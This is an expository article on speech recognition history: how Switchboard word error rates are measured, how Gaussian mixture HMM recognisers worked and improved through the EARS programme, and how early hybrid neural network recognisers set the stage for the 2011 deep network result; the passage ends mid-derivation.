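# The 2011 drop in Switchboard word error rate from deep neural networks

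## How Switchboard recognition is tested and how the older recognisers worked

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Ordinary telephone conversation has long been one of its hardest standard tasks, and the best-known recordings for that task in American English come from a collection called Switchboard. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) reported that a deep neural network cut their recogniser's word error rate on one set of phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. The 27.4% came from a system that used Gaussian mixtures, then the standard way of modelling speech sounds.

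Judging from those two percentages how big a step this was requires knowing which calls were in the test, how errors were counted and, above all, what kind of older system the new one was compared with.

### The Switchboard calls

Texas Instruments recorded the original collection, Switchboard-1, in 1990 and 1991 with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993) describes about 2,400 two-sided calls among 543 speakers from all over the United States. A computer handled the calls without a human operator. It rang the second person, played a recorded prompt with a topic, and stored each side of the call on its own channel. There were about 70 topics, and the software never paired the same two people twice or gave anyone the same topic twice. The user manual, the Linguistic Data Consortium's *SWITCHBOARD*, reproduces prompts on fishing,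 gardening, drug testing at work and the federal budget.

The manual also prints a typical excerpt, from a call about air quality. One speaker starts a sentence about Dallas, drops it, and restarts with "you can just, you can see it". Later she breaks off in the middle of the word "Texas". The two speakers talk over each other, and the transcriber noted a sound like running water and guessed that someone was washing dishes.

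Switchboard was originally collected for research on identifying speakers, as Hain, Woodland and colleagues note in *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (2003), but it also became the main training data for recognising conversational English. Its catalogue entry lists about 260 hours of speech, though recognition papers, including *Deep Speech* (2014), usually call it the 300-hour Switchboard set.

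Conversational speech is harder to recognise than dictation partly because people in conversation do not pronounce words in full. In *Modeling Systematic Variations in Pronunciation via a Language-Dependent Hidden Speaking Mode*, Ostendorf, Byrne and colleagues give the example of "because", which may lose its whole first syllable, and note that small grammatical words can shrink to a few milliseconds of sound. They also cite a 1995 experiment by the research institute SRI, in which the same speakers produced the same sequences of words over the telephone in three ways. The recogniser got 52.6% of words wrong in spontaneous conversation, 37.4% when the speakers acted the conversation out, and 28.8% when they read it aloud. Since the words were identical, the gap has to come from the sound rather than from vocabulary or grammar, and the sound is the part of the problem that the 2011 network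 addressed.

### Counting errors

The measure throughout is word error rate, or WER. A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a human transcript, the reference, and counts the wrong words (substitutions, *S*), the missing words (deletions, *D*) and the extra words (insertions, *I*). It then divides the total by the number of words in the reference, *N*:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

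Suppose a caller says "you can just see it" and the recogniser outputs "you could see it too". The output has one substitution ("could" for "can"), one deletion ("just") and one insertion ("too"). Three errors on five words give a word error rate of 60%. Two strings of words can usually be lined up in more than one way. The scoring program uses the alignment with the fewest errors, according to *The Rich Transcription Spring 2003 (RT-03S) Evaluation Plan* (2003), which sets out the scoring rules for one of the official US tests.

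In March 2000, NIST, the US standards institute, tested recognisers from several laboratories on 42,993 words of telephone speech. NIST (2000) lists the Cambridge University system with 15.2% substitutions, 7.7% deletions and 2.5% insertions, which add up to a WER of 25.4%, or roughly 10,900 errors. The system got 77.1% of the words correct, and its WER is 2.5 points higher than the remaining 22.9% because insertions count as errors even though they correspond to no word in the reference. For the same reason, a very bad system can score above 100%.

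The word error rate depends partly on scoring conventions. Before scoring, NIST applies a mapping file to both transcripts so that spelling variants of words like "uh-huh" match. Under the 2003 plan, NIST also expands contractions and splits hyphenated words. A system is not penalised for leaving out half-spoken words and filled pauses such as "uh", but these still count towards *N*, which lowers the rate slightly. These conventions matter little when two systems are scored on the same test under the same rules, but they matter more when the figures come from different years.

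A fall in WER from 27.4% to 18.5% is an *absolute* reduction of 8.9 percentage points. Dividing that by the starting rate gives the *relative* reduction, which is just under a third. The same 8.9-point fall from 50% would be a relative reduction of only 18%, while a three-point fall from 9% to 6% is a relative reduction of a third. Researchers usually compare advances at different levels of error by their relative reductions, reasoning that each remaining error is harder to remove than the last. This convention makes late progress look larger than it would on a plot of the raw percentages.

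### The test sets, and why their scores do not line up

The English test set from NIST's 2000 evaluation is called Hub5'00. The Linguistic Data Consortium's catalogue entry for its transcripts, *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Transcripts* (2002), lists 40 conversations. Twenty are previously unreleased Switchboard calls, which make up Hub5'00-SWB. The other twenty come from CallHome, a collection of calls on no set topic, mostly between relatives and close friends.

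CallHome is much the harder half. In *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech*, Hain, Woodland and colleagues report that the Cambridge system's word error rate was 19.3% on the Switchboard calls, 31.4% on CallHome and 25.4% overall. "The Hub5'00 score" is therefore ambiguous unless a paper states which half it means, and *Deep Speech* notes that researchers often report new results on the easier half alone. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) gives two reasons for the gap. The first is that strangers, like those on the Switchboard calls, speak more formally than friends do. The second is that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations, so a low score on that half partly reflects training on the same voices.

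The main test set of the 2011 paper came from RT-03S, NIST's spring 2003 evaluation, which included about six hours of English telephone speech. *2003 NIST Rich Transcription Evaluation Data* (Fiscus, Doddington and colleagues, 2007) describes this speech as five-minute excerpts from 72 conversations. Half of the conversations come from Fisher, a later and much larger collection gathered in much the same way as Switchboard. They form RT03S-FSH, the set used to measure the 27.4% and 18.5% word error rates. The other 36 come from Switchboard Cellular, a collection of mobile phone calls.

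Word error rate varies widely with the source of the calls. In one experiment, Hain and colleagues ran a single model on three kinds of call and got 24.9% on Switchboard-1, 41.3% on the later Switchboard-2 collection and 41.7% on cellular calls. Mobile phones can't fully explain the higher error rates, because the Switchboard-2 calls in that test were not cellular.

Comparing error rates from different years can be misleading because the test calls change. Cambridge's system scored 39.5% in NIST's 1998 evaluation and 25.4% in 2000, a fall of 14 points. When Hain and colleagues ran the 2000 system on the 1998 calls, it scored 35.0%, so less than five of the 14 points came from the recogniser. The rest came from the change in calls. Hain and colleagues suggest that the Switchboard speakers in the 2000 set stumbled less and that the recordings were cleaner.

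The mix of calls kept changing after that. The 2002 test had 20 conversations each from Switchboard-1, Switchboard-2 and the cellular collection, and none from CallHome, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2002 Rich Transcription Broadcast News and Conversational Telephone Speech*. In 2000 NIST let research systems start from audio that people had already divided into stretches of speech, which *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) warns can make scores artificially low. In 2003 NIST supplied no division, so each laboratory had to produce its own. Scores can therefore be compared safely only between systems tested on the same set of calls.

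### Inside a GMM-HMM recogniser

Nearly every serious recogniser of the 1990s and 2000s combined Gaussian mixture models with a hidden Markov model, a design called the GMM-HMM. *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2007) is the standard account of it.

The recogniser first turns the sound into numbers. Every 10 milliseconds it takes an overlapping window of sound about 25 milliseconds long and computes *features* that describe how the energy in that window is spread over low and high frequencies. Each step is called a frame. The Cambridge systems used 39 features per frame: 13 for the frame itself, 13 for how fast those values are changing, and 13 for how fast that rate is itself changing. Five minutes of audio from one caller produces 30,000 frames.

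Next the system needs a model of what each word should sound like. A pronunciation dictionary spells words out in phones, the basic sounds of a language. English has about 40 phones, and "bat" has three. The hidden Markov model represents each phone as a chain of states, usually three, for roughly its beginning, middle and end. At every frame the model either stays in the same state or moves to the next, with a fixed probability for each, so one model can cover both a slow and a fast "bat". The states are "hidden" because the recogniser has only the sound and must infer which state produced it.

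Forty phone models are far too few. The "oo" in "mood" and the "oo" in "cool" share a dictionary symbol but sound quite different, because the neighbouring consonants affect the vowel. The usual remedy is the *triphone*, a separate model for each phone in each combination of left and right neighbour. With 40 phones this gives 64,000 possible triphones, most of them too rare in any training set for reliable estimates, so designers pool similar states. A decision tree splits all the versions of a state, such as the middle state of one vowel, by questions about context (is the sound on the left a nasal?), using the questions that best fit the training data. The versions in each leaf share one set of parameters and form a *tied triphone state*. A large system has between 1,000 and 10,000 of these. The tree also assigns a state to triphones that never occurred in training.

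For each tied state the system then needs a score: how probable is this frame if the speaker is in this state? This is the job of the Gaussian mixture. A single Gaussian is a bell-shaped cloud in the 39-dimensional space of features, with a centre $\mu$ and a spread $\Sigma$. The sounds that belong to one state do not form one neat cloud, so the model adds up several with weights $c$:

$$b_j(y) = \sum_{m} c_{jm}\, \mathcal{N}(y;\, \mu_{jm}, \Sigma_{jm})$$

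Here $y$ is the list of features for one frame and $b_j(y)$ is its score under state $j$. The triphone models in Cambridge's 2000 system had 6,165 speech states with 16 Gaussians each, or close to 100,000 Gaussians in all.

These recognisers have two known weaknesses. Each Gaussian usually treats the features as uncorrelated, which saves parameters but ignores the correlation that remains. The hidden Markov model also treats each frame as independent of its neighbours once the state is known, although speech carries over from one hundredth of a second to the next. Gales and Young describe the features for change over time as a heuristic attempt to make up for this second weakness.

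Training fits the Gaussians to data by repeatedly estimating which frames belong to which state and refitting them. The basic method, maximum likelihood training, makes the recorded sound as probable as possible given the correct transcript. Discriminative training also adjusts the parameters so that the correct transcript scores higher than competing ones. The Gaussian system in the 2011 comparison used discriminative training, so it was a more advanced baseline than one trained only by maximum likelihood.

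The last component, the language model, does not use the audio. It gives the probability of a sequence of words, and the standard *N*-gram form predicts each word from the one, two or three before it, using counts from large collections of text. Cambridge combined transcripts of phone calls with broadcast news because there was never enough transcribed conversation.

Recognition puts the parts together. Write $Y$ for the whole sequence of frames and $w$ for a candidate sequence of words. The recogniser looks for the most probable words given the sound, and by Bayes' rule that is the sequence with the largest product of two terms:

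$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w}\; p(Y \mid w)\, P(w)$$

The first term, the acoustic likelihood, comes from the Gaussian mixtures and the Markov chain, and the second comes from the language model. To balance the two, developers multiply the logarithm of the language model term by a hand-tuned constant, typically between 8 and 20, and add a penalty for each word. There are too many possible sentences to score them all, so the search works through the audio frame by frame and drops candidates whose scores fall too far below the best.

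The 2011 system kept most of this design, including the tied triphone states and the Markov chain, but used a neural network to score the frames.

### One pass or several

*Single-pass speaker-independent* recognition runs that search once and uses the same models for every caller, without adjusting them to each voice. Both figures in the 2011 headline result are for this kind of recognition.

The strongest Gaussian systems decoded the audio in several passes. Even a first transcript with a third of its words wrong was good enough to estimate characteristics of the speaker's voice. The system could stretch or squeeze the frequency scale to suit the length of the speaker's vocal tract, or shift the centres of all its Gaussians towards that voice, and then decode the audio again. Early passes could also store a *lattice*, a compact graph of the likely alternatives, so that slower and more detailed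 models only had to choose among those. At the end, the developers could merge the outputs of several different systems word by word.

Hain and colleagues published the Cambridge system's error rate on Hub5'00 after each stage of processing. The table shows the rates for the stages in the main branch.

| Stage | What it adds | Switchboard half | CallHome half | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 1998 set-up, used only to estimate vocal tract length and gender | 31.7% | 45.4% | 38.6% |
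| Pass 2 | Frequency scaling per speaker, discriminative training, larger vocabulary, longer word contexts | 25.5% | 38.1% | 31.8% |
| Pass 3 | Adaptation of the Gaussians to each speaker, smoother language model | 22.9% | 35.7% | 29.3% |
| Pass 4 | Fuller adaptation, pronunciation probabilities, choice of words by their individual probability | 20.9% | 33.5% | 27.2% |
| Pass 5 | Phone models with two neighbours on each side | 20.3% | 32.7% | 26.6% |
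| Pass 6 | A second, finer adaptation | 20.3% | 32.6% | 26.5% |
| Combination | Merged output of four model sets | 19.3% | 31.4% | 25.4% |

Repeated decoding accounts for only part of the fall from 38.6% to 25.4%. The first pass used older models with a smaller vocabulary, and much of the large drop at the second pass came from better training. The second pass is a fairer starting point. From there, the error rate on the Switchboard half falls from 25.5% to 19.3%, a relative reduction of 24%, although the 25.5% already includes the benefit of frequency scaling from the pass before. Later passes also introduced richer models, so adaptation explains only some of that reduction.

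Other groups besides Cambridge did this too. *The SRI March 2000 Hub-5 Conversational Speech Transcription System* (Stolcke, Bratt and colleagues, 2000) describes four passes, each using adapted models or more detailed ones than the pass before. Running several passes took so much computing time that NIST's 2002 evaluation had a separate category for systems that took no more than ten times the length of the recording.

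A Gaussian system could therefore cut its errors by about a quarter between an early pass and its final output while still scoring every frame with Gaussian mixtures. The headline 2011 result, a reduction of a third, compares two single-pass systems, so the reduction would not necessarily be as large against the best Gaussian system.

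## 1992 to 2010: what Gaussian mixture systems gained, and when

Error rates for Gaussian mixture recognisers fell fast between 2000 and 2004, after slower progress in the 1990s. There are few public results after 2004. The usual account, which people in the field sometimes gave themselves, is that these systems improved slowly for two decades until neural networks overtook them. After NIST's 1997 evaluation, for example, ISIP, a speech group at Mississippi State University, wrote of "slow but considerable improvement", a description that fits the 1990s better than the years that followed.

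### Three figures from three sets of calls

The best-known short history is by Saon, Kuo and colleagues at IBM. In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), they give a word error rate of 43% for a good recogniser in 1995, 19.3% for Cambridge in 2000 and 15.2% for IBM's entry in a 2004 evaluation, which they place at the height of Gaussian technology. If these figures are treated as one series, the error rate more than halved in the first five years, then fell by only about a fifth in the next four.

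But each figure comes from different calls. The 43% is from an IBM system in 1995, before the Switchboard conversations in Cambridge's 2000 test were released, so the two systems cannot have been tested on the same calls. The 19.3% covers only the Switchboard half of the 2000 test. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports that a later IBM system scored 15.2% on NIST's 2004 test set, 16.1% on the 2003 test and 13.0% on a set of calls used for development. The choice of calls alone could therefore change the score by about three points, and the apparent gain between 2000 and 2004 is only about four.

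Earlier figures are even harder to compare. The first published word error rate on Switchboard, from 1993, was about 78%, but Hain and colleagues point out that the researchers who reported it were mainly trying to identify topics and speakers, and had trained on a small part of the collection. In NIST's autumn 1997 evaluation, six laboratories had overall word error rates between 44.9% and 50.2%. Carnegie Mellon had the best result on the Switchboard-2 calls in that test, 35.1%.

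One entry in the March 2000 evaluation does support the view that progress was slow. Dragon, a maker of dictation software, submitted its 1998 system, and NIST measured its word error rate at 30.0%. The new systems from AT&T, BBN and SRI got 29.0%, 29.1% and 30.2%. Only Cambridge, at 25.4%, clearly beat Dragon's two-year-old system. Dragon may have been unusually strong in 1998, so this is weak evidence about how much any one laboratory had improved.

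The better evidence comes from running old and new systems on the same calls. *CU-HTK April 2002 Switchboard System* (Woodland, Evermann and colleagues, 2002) reports such a comparison for Cambridge's own recognisers. On Hub5'00-SWB, which was part of the development set, word error rate fell from 19.3% with the 2000 system to 18.3% with the 2001 system and 16.4% with the 2002 system. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison on the 2003 test.

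| Calls | Earlier system | Later system | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST 1998 test | 39.5% (Cambridge, 1998) | 35.0% (Cambridge, 2000) | 11% |
| Hub5'00-SWB | 19.3% (Cambridge, 2000) | 16.4% (Cambridge, 2002) | 15% |
| NIST spring 2003 test, all calls | 20.4% (best entry, 2003) | 16.1% (IBM, 2004) | 21% |

In every row, the later team had already used those calls for development, which probably lowered the later error rate. The effect looks small, because Cambridge's 2002 system got 24.2% on its whole development set and 23.9% on that year's unseen test. The last row also compares two different laboratories, and IBM had far more training data than anyone had in 2003. Even so, the gains were not shrinking. The small final gain in IBM's short history is at least partly a result of switching to other calls.

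### Where the gains came from

The gains came from many techniques. CUED, Cambridge University's engineering department, reports in a history of its recognisers that it added new ones for almost every evaluation. The gains are hard to add up because most papers report a technique's gain on their own test set, on top of whatever else their system used.

The cleanest accounting came late, from Microsoft. In December 2011, four months after the headline result, Seide, Li and colleagues, in *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, took a Gaussian system trained on 309 hours of Switchboard and switched on the standard techniques one after another. These are the scores on Hub5'00-SWB:

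| Gaussian system | Word error rate | Reduction from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Basic features, maximum likelihood training | 28.7% | |
| + HLDA | 26.5% | 8% |
| + discriminative training | 23.6% | 11% |
| + VTLN | 21.5% | 9% |
| + fMLLR | 20.4% | 5% |

Together the four techniques removed about 29% of the errors. (Their individual percentages add up to 33%, but each applies only to the errors still left.) The 23.6% error rate in the middle is the Gaussian baseline of the headline 2011 comparison on this test set. That baseline used HLDA and discriminative training, but neither method of speaker adaptation.

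**HLDA**, or heteroscedastic linear discriminant analysis, is a learned projection of the features. Developers start with 52 numbers per frame, the usual 39 plus 13 that measure third-order change over time, and use a matrix to project them down to 39. Training chooses the matrix by maximum likelihood, under a model in which the distribution of the 39 kept dimensions differs between speech sounds, while all sounds share a single Gaussian for the 13 discarded ones. The discarded dimensions therefore carry the least information about which sound was spoken. The projection also makes the remaining features nearly uncorrelated within each Gaussian, as the model assumes. "Heteroscedastic" means that each class may have its own spread, whereas the older linear discriminant analysis assumed one spread for all classes.

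**Discriminative training** came in two main forms. The first, maximum mutual information or MMI, raises the probability of the correct transcript $w_r$ of each training recording $Y_r$ relative to every transcript the recogniser might have produced:

$$F_{\text{MMI}} = \sum_r \log \frac{p(Y_r \mid w_r)^{\kappa}\, P(w_r)}{\sum_{w} p(Y_r \mid w)^{\kappa}\, P(w)}$$

The constant $\kappa$ scales down the acoustic scores so that more of the competing transcripts count. The sum in the denominator runs over all possible sentences, which developers approximate with a lattice of likely alternatives. With 265 hours of training speech, Hain and colleagues got a word error rate of 45.6% on the 1998 calls with maximum likelihood training and 41.4% with MMI. With 68 hours, the relative gain from MMI was smaller, about 6%.

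MMI gives no credit for a transcript that is nearly right. The second form, minimum phone error or MPE, replaces the objective with an average of transcript accuracy, weighted by how probable the model finds each transcript:

$$F_{\text{MPE}} = \sum_r \frac{\sum_{w} p(Y_r \mid w)^{\kappa}\, P(w)\, A(w, w_r)}{\sum_{w} p(Y_r \mid w)^{\kappa}\, P(w)}$$

Here $A(w, w_r)$ is the number of correct phones in $w$ minus the number wrongly inserted. MPE lowered the error rate from 41.4% to 40.8%. Plain MPE overfits badly, though. In one of the Cambridge experiments, with 68 hours of speech, it cut the error rate on the training data from 41.8% to 28.5% but raised it on the test calls from 46.6% to 50.7%. Pulling each Gaussian back towards its maximum likelihood estimate, most strongly for Gaussians with little data, lowered the test error rate to 43.1%.

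IBM then applied the MPE objective to the features themselves, a method called fMPE, which Povey, Kingsbury and colleagues (2005), in *FMPE*, introduced. For every frame the system computes how well each of 100,000 Gaussians explains the sound, and adds the same information from neighbouring frames. The result is a list $h_t$ of about 700,000 numbers, most of them close to zero. A matrix $M$ projects this list down to a small correction, and the system adds the correction to the ordinary features $x_t$:

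$$y_t = x_t + M h_t$$

The matrix starts at zero, so the new features are at first identical to the old ones. Gradient descent on the MPE objective then adjusts the matrix's millions of entries. On the 2003 test, one of IBM's speaker-adapted systems had a word error rate of 22.1% with maximum likelihood training, 20.6% with MPE, 20.2% with fMPE and 19.2% with both. Chen and colleagues call fMPE their most important development "without a doubt". They also compare it to the neural-network features that other laboratories were by then feeding into Gaussian systems, since both are learned nonlinear transformations of the input. Microsoft's table does not include fMPE.

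Vocal tract length normalisation (**VTLN**) scales the frequencies of each speaker's speech by a single factor to suit their vocal tract. Microsoft's version tries 20 factors between 0.80 and 1.18 and keeps the one that makes the recognised speech most probable. In a Cambridge experiment, applying VTLN only at test time reduced the error rate from 42.1% to 41.1%, while applying it to the training speakers as well reduced it to 38.0%. Normalising the training speakers presumably helped because the Gaussians no longer had to spread out to cover both long and short vocal tracts.

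**fMLLR** (feature-space maximum likelihood linear regression) corrects for the speaker more flexibly than VTLN. It multiplies each frame's features by a matrix and adds a constant vector, both specific to the speaker. With 39 features, the system has to estimate 1,560 numbers per speaker, compared with one for VTLN. It chooses the values that make the speaker's audio most probable given the system's first transcript. The older MLLR method shifts the Gaussians instead of the features.

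Another large gain, also missing from Microsoft's table, came from **combining systems**. NIST's program ROVER aligns the transcripts from several recognisers and chooses each word by vote, optionally weighted by the recognisers' confidence scores. This helps only if the recognisers make different mistakes, so Cambridge kept one set of models without HLDA in its 2002 system, though it was worse than the others. Merging six outputs cut the word error rate on the development set from 25.7% for the best single output to 24.2%. Voting helps much less when one system is far ahead. When NIST used ROVER to combine entries from the 2000 evaluation, the error rate was 25.1%, against 25.4% for Cambridge alone.

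IBM's 2004 system used the transcript from one model to adapt the next, rather than combining the models' outputs by voting. Its first, speaker-independent pass had a word error rate of 28.0% on the 2003 test. After two adapted passes, a larger language model and a final step that chose words by their individual probability, the rate was 16.1%. Part of that drop came from larger acoustic models in the later passes, as in Cambridge's 2000 system.

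Gaussian systems had also done better than Microsoft's column shows. Microsoft's Gaussian system had a word error rate of 21.5% with HLDA, discriminative training and VTLN. Cambridge's 2002 system had 20.1% on the same calls at the same stage, before any further adaptation. The comparison is rough because the two used different language models, but the Gaussian techniques in the 2011 study were mostly about a decade old and performed about as well as they had then.

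### The EARS programme

Much of the progress after 2002 took place inside EARS (Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text), a US programme that DARPA started that year, when typical error rates on telephone conversation were 25–30%. Its goal was a fivefold reduction in five years, which Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* called "extremely ambitious". According to the programme description, which the digital rights group EFF hosts, machines were to search, summarise and translate the transcripts, and people were to read them instead of listening to recordings.

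*EARS STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004), presented at a meeting of the programme's researchers, set out the targets. Errors had to fall by an average of 27% a year, and DARPA would use the results to decide whether to continue. The systems also had to become much faster. The programme measured progress on a fixed set of Fisher calls, so that changes in the test would not distort the comparison, and withheld the reference transcripts and detailed results.

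| Year | Target | Time allowed, as a multiple of the recording's length | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | baseline | unlimited | 27.8% |
| 2003 | 22.2% | unlimited | 17.4% |
| 2004 | 15.6% | 20 | 13.5% |
| 2005 | 10.0% | 10 | |
| 2007 | 5.6% | 1 | |

Gaussian systems beat the first two targets, the second with a joint system from the US company BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI. Word error rate fell from 27.8% to 13.5% in two years, a relative reduction of about half, which is more than the one-third reduction that made the 2011 result famous. The baseline was a BBN system and not necessarily the best one of 2002, so part of the first year's drop may reflect differences between laboratories. The second year's relative drop of 22% doesn't have this problem, and it is close to IBM's 21% on the 2003 test.

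Woodland also noted that results on this fixed set were very similar to those on RT03S-FSH, the main test set of the 2011 paper. With unlimited computing time, the best Gaussian systems of 2003 therefore probably had a word error rate near 17% or 18% on RT03S-FSH.

Much of the later gain came from more data. EARS needed far more transcribed speech than before (Strassel, 2004, *Linguistic Resources for Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text*), and the Fisher collection supplied it for English telephone calls. To transcribe about 2,000 hours of calls, the programme accepted quick transcripts of lower quality than usual. When IBM went from 360 hours of conversation to 2,100, its error rate on the 2003 test fell from 30.2% to 25.9%, a relative reduction of 14%. Chen and colleagues attribute about half of that reduction to the acoustic model and the rest to the language model, which learned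 from the same transcripts. They judged the total effect of the data roughly equal to that of the new algorithms.

EARS ended in 2004, three years before its last target date, and it is unclear why DARPA stopped it. Missed targets on telephone speech can't be the reason, given the results above, but the programme had separate targets for news broadcasts, and Woodland called the remaining telephone targets "extremely challenging" even while reporting success. The laboratories had also begun asking for a change in scoring, because human transcribers often disagreed about the same stretch of speech and no recogniser could get its error rate below that level of disagreement.

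### After 2004

The official record on English telephone speech has a gap after this point. Saon and colleagues' history lists no results between IBM's 15.2% and the neural networks. In December 2011, Microsoft cited work published in 2006 as an outside comparison for its Gaussian systems. That work had error rates of 17–18% on similar test sets after training on 2,000 hours.

Researchers and funding had moved to other problems. In 2005 DARPA began funding GALE, a programme for recognising and translating Arabic and Mandarin news, with teams led by IBM, BBN and SRI, which had all worked on EARS. NIST was also testing recognisers on meetings, and Mirghafori, Stolcke and colleagues (2004) describe adapting SRI's telephone system to them in *From Switchboard to Meetings*. Gaussian techniques kept producing gains in the new settings. Chen and colleagues report that fMPE reduced errors by a further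 5–10% over MPE alone on tasks as different as Mandarin news and European Parliament speeches.

Gaussian mixture systems also showed signs of diminishing returns. The gains from different techniques overlapped. HLDA improved a Cambridge system by 1.8 points with maximum likelihood training but only 1.3 after MPE, and the relative gain from MLLR likewise shrank from 8% to 5%. Larger models eventually stopped helping too. Saon and colleagues recall that IBM's Gaussian models stopped improving beyond roughly 10,000 states, and suspect this was because each state needs enough data of its own. In Microsoft's system, using more than 40 Gaussians per state brought no improvement under maximum likelihood training.

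The last few points also took a lot of computing time. The first three passes of Cambridge's 2002 system took 67 times the length of the recording and reached 26.7%, while the full system took 320 times the length to reach 23.9%. The sixfold increase in data that helped so much in 2004 was also hard to repeat. If about half of its 14% gain came from the acoustic model, six times as much speech had made the Gaussians only about 7% better.

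So Gaussian systems would probably have improved more slowly after 2004 even if EARS had continued, but there is no good evidence that they had reached a technical ceiling. Errors fell by about a fifth in the programme's last year, partly because of a new method. The six years without recorded progress seem much more likely to have resulted from the end of the evaluations, which had given several strong laboratories a reason to focus their full effort on the same test.

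The gap also allowed good practice to decline, or at least gave few people a reason to maintain it. Microsoft's best Gaussian system in 2011, trained on 2,000 hours of data and using several adapted passes, had a word error rate of 17.1% on Hub5'00-SWB. Cambridge had reached 16.4% on the same calls nine years earlier with 282 hours of training data, though its system used a great deal of computing time and had been developed using those calls.

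## 1989 to 2011: from small hybrid networks to the deep network for tied triphone states

The idea of putting a neural network inside a hidden Markov model was more than twenty years old when Microsoft applied it to Switchboard in 2011. Researchers had built working speech recognisers this way by the early 1990s, but Gaussian mixtures remained the standard. The 2011 network had many more layers and far more weights than the early ones, and, unlike theirs, its outputs represented tied triphone states.

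### Turning a classifier into a score for the Markov model

The Markov model needs $p(x \mid q)$, the probability of a frame of sound $x$ given the state $q$, and Gaussian mixtures supply it directly. A neural network that classifies frames gives the reverse, $P(q \mid x)$, the probability of each state given the sound.

The networks of that time were multilayer perceptrons. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the layer below by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. During training, the network receives a frame and a target for each output, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The backpropagation algorithm works backward from the last layer to the first to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

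It is not obvious that outputs trained on ones and zeros should be probabilities. Bourlard and Wellekens, in *Links Between Markov Models and Multilayer Perceptrons*, a paper from 1988, proved that they are. Their network also took its previous decision as an input, but the core of the argument works without that. Suppose the same input occurs $n$ times in the training data, and $n_q$ of those times it belongs to class $q$. If the network's output for that class is $g$, the total squared error is

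$$n_q\,(g-1)^2 + (n-n_q)\,g^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $g = n_q/n$. The best output is therefore the fraction of this input's occurrences that belonged to the class, which estimates $P(q \mid x)$. The result doesn't depend on the number of layers, and it also holds for error measures based on entropy. But it assumes that the network has enough weights and that training doesn't get stuck in a poor solution.

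Bayes' rule then converts this probability into the one the Markov model needs:

$$p(x \mid q) = \frac{P(q \mid x)\; p(x)}{P(q)}$$

The recogniser can ignore $p(x)$ because it is the same for every state at a given frame and so doesn't affect which transcript scores highest. That leaves $P(q \mid x)/P(q)$, the network's output divided by the state's *prior*, which is how often the state occurs in the training data. This ratio is usually called a scaled likelihood.

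A made-up example shows why the division matters. Of 100,000 training frames, 30,000 are silence and 1,000 belong to the sound "f". Two hundred of the frames sound exactly like $x$, a faint hiss, and of these 120 are silence, 12 are "f" and the rest are other sounds. A perfectly trained network outputs 0.60 for silence and 0.06 for "f". Dividing by the priors, 0.30 and 0.01, gives scores of 2 for silence and 6 for "f". The score for "f" is higher because the hiss is three times as common among "f" frames (12 in 1,000) as among silence frames (120 in 30,000). Silence had the higher output only because it has 30 times as many frames. The dictionary, the Markov chain and the language model already determine how often each sound should come up, so leaving the priors in would count that information twice.

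In practice, the division greatly improved recognition. In *A Continuous Speech Recognition System Embedding MLP into HMM*, Bourlard and Morgan tested a small network on one German speaker with a vocabulary of 918 words. Without the division, the recognition rate (100% minus the word error rate) was 27.3% with one frame of input and 40.9% with nine. With the division, the rates were 49.7% and 51.9%. The division slightly worsened the classification of individual frames, so the improvement came entirely from a better fit with the rest of the recogniser.

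Even then, the network only matched a conventional system, which scored 52.6%. After Bourlard and Morgan improved the training labels by repeatedly realigning them with the audio, a network with no hidden layer scored 65.3%, against 56.9% for the conventional system. When they repeated the test on three speakers with cruder starting labels, the network's advantage ranged from 0.1 to 5.3 points.

These *hybrid* recognisers nevertheless addressed both weaknesses of the Gaussian systems described earlier. A network does not need uncorrelated features, and it can take several neighbouring frames as input, so its output reflects how the sound changes over time. But with a nine-frame window, each frame contributes to nine successive scores, which the Markov model multiplies as if they were separate evidence. Bourlard and Morgan showed that if frames were independent, multiplying these scores would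 raise the ordinary likelihood to the ninth power. To compensate, they had to increase the penalty for starting a new word.

### Why Gaussian mixtures remained the standard

The fullest early test was in English. In *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition*, Renals, Morgan and colleagues (1994) put a network into SRI's recogniser, which then used Gaussian mixtures, and tested it on Resource Management, a DARPA task with a 991-word vocabulary. The network took 26 features from each of nine frames (234 inputs) and had one hidden layer of about 1,000 units and 69 outputs, one per phone class, for a total of roughly 300,000 weights.

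| Recogniser | Word error rate, February 1991 test |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, one model per phone | 11.0% |
| Network, one output per phone | 5.8% |
| Gaussian mixtures, over 3,000 context-dependent models | 3.8% |
| Network combined with the context-dependent Gaussian system | 3.2% |

The network made 47% fewer errors than a Gaussian system that also ignored context, a larger relative reduction than the one in 2011. But every serious recogniser modelled context by then, and SRI's full Gaussian system made a third fewer errors than the network, using 35 times as many parameters. On two further test sets, the full system was again more accurate than the network, and combining the two again improved on the full system alone.

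The obvious remedy was to give the network context-dependent outputs too. Renals and colleagues considered one output for every phone in every context and rejected it because it "scales badly". They proposed splitting the probability in two instead. For a phone $c$ and a context class $d$,

$$P(c, d \mid x) = P(d \mid x)\; P(c \mid d, x)$$

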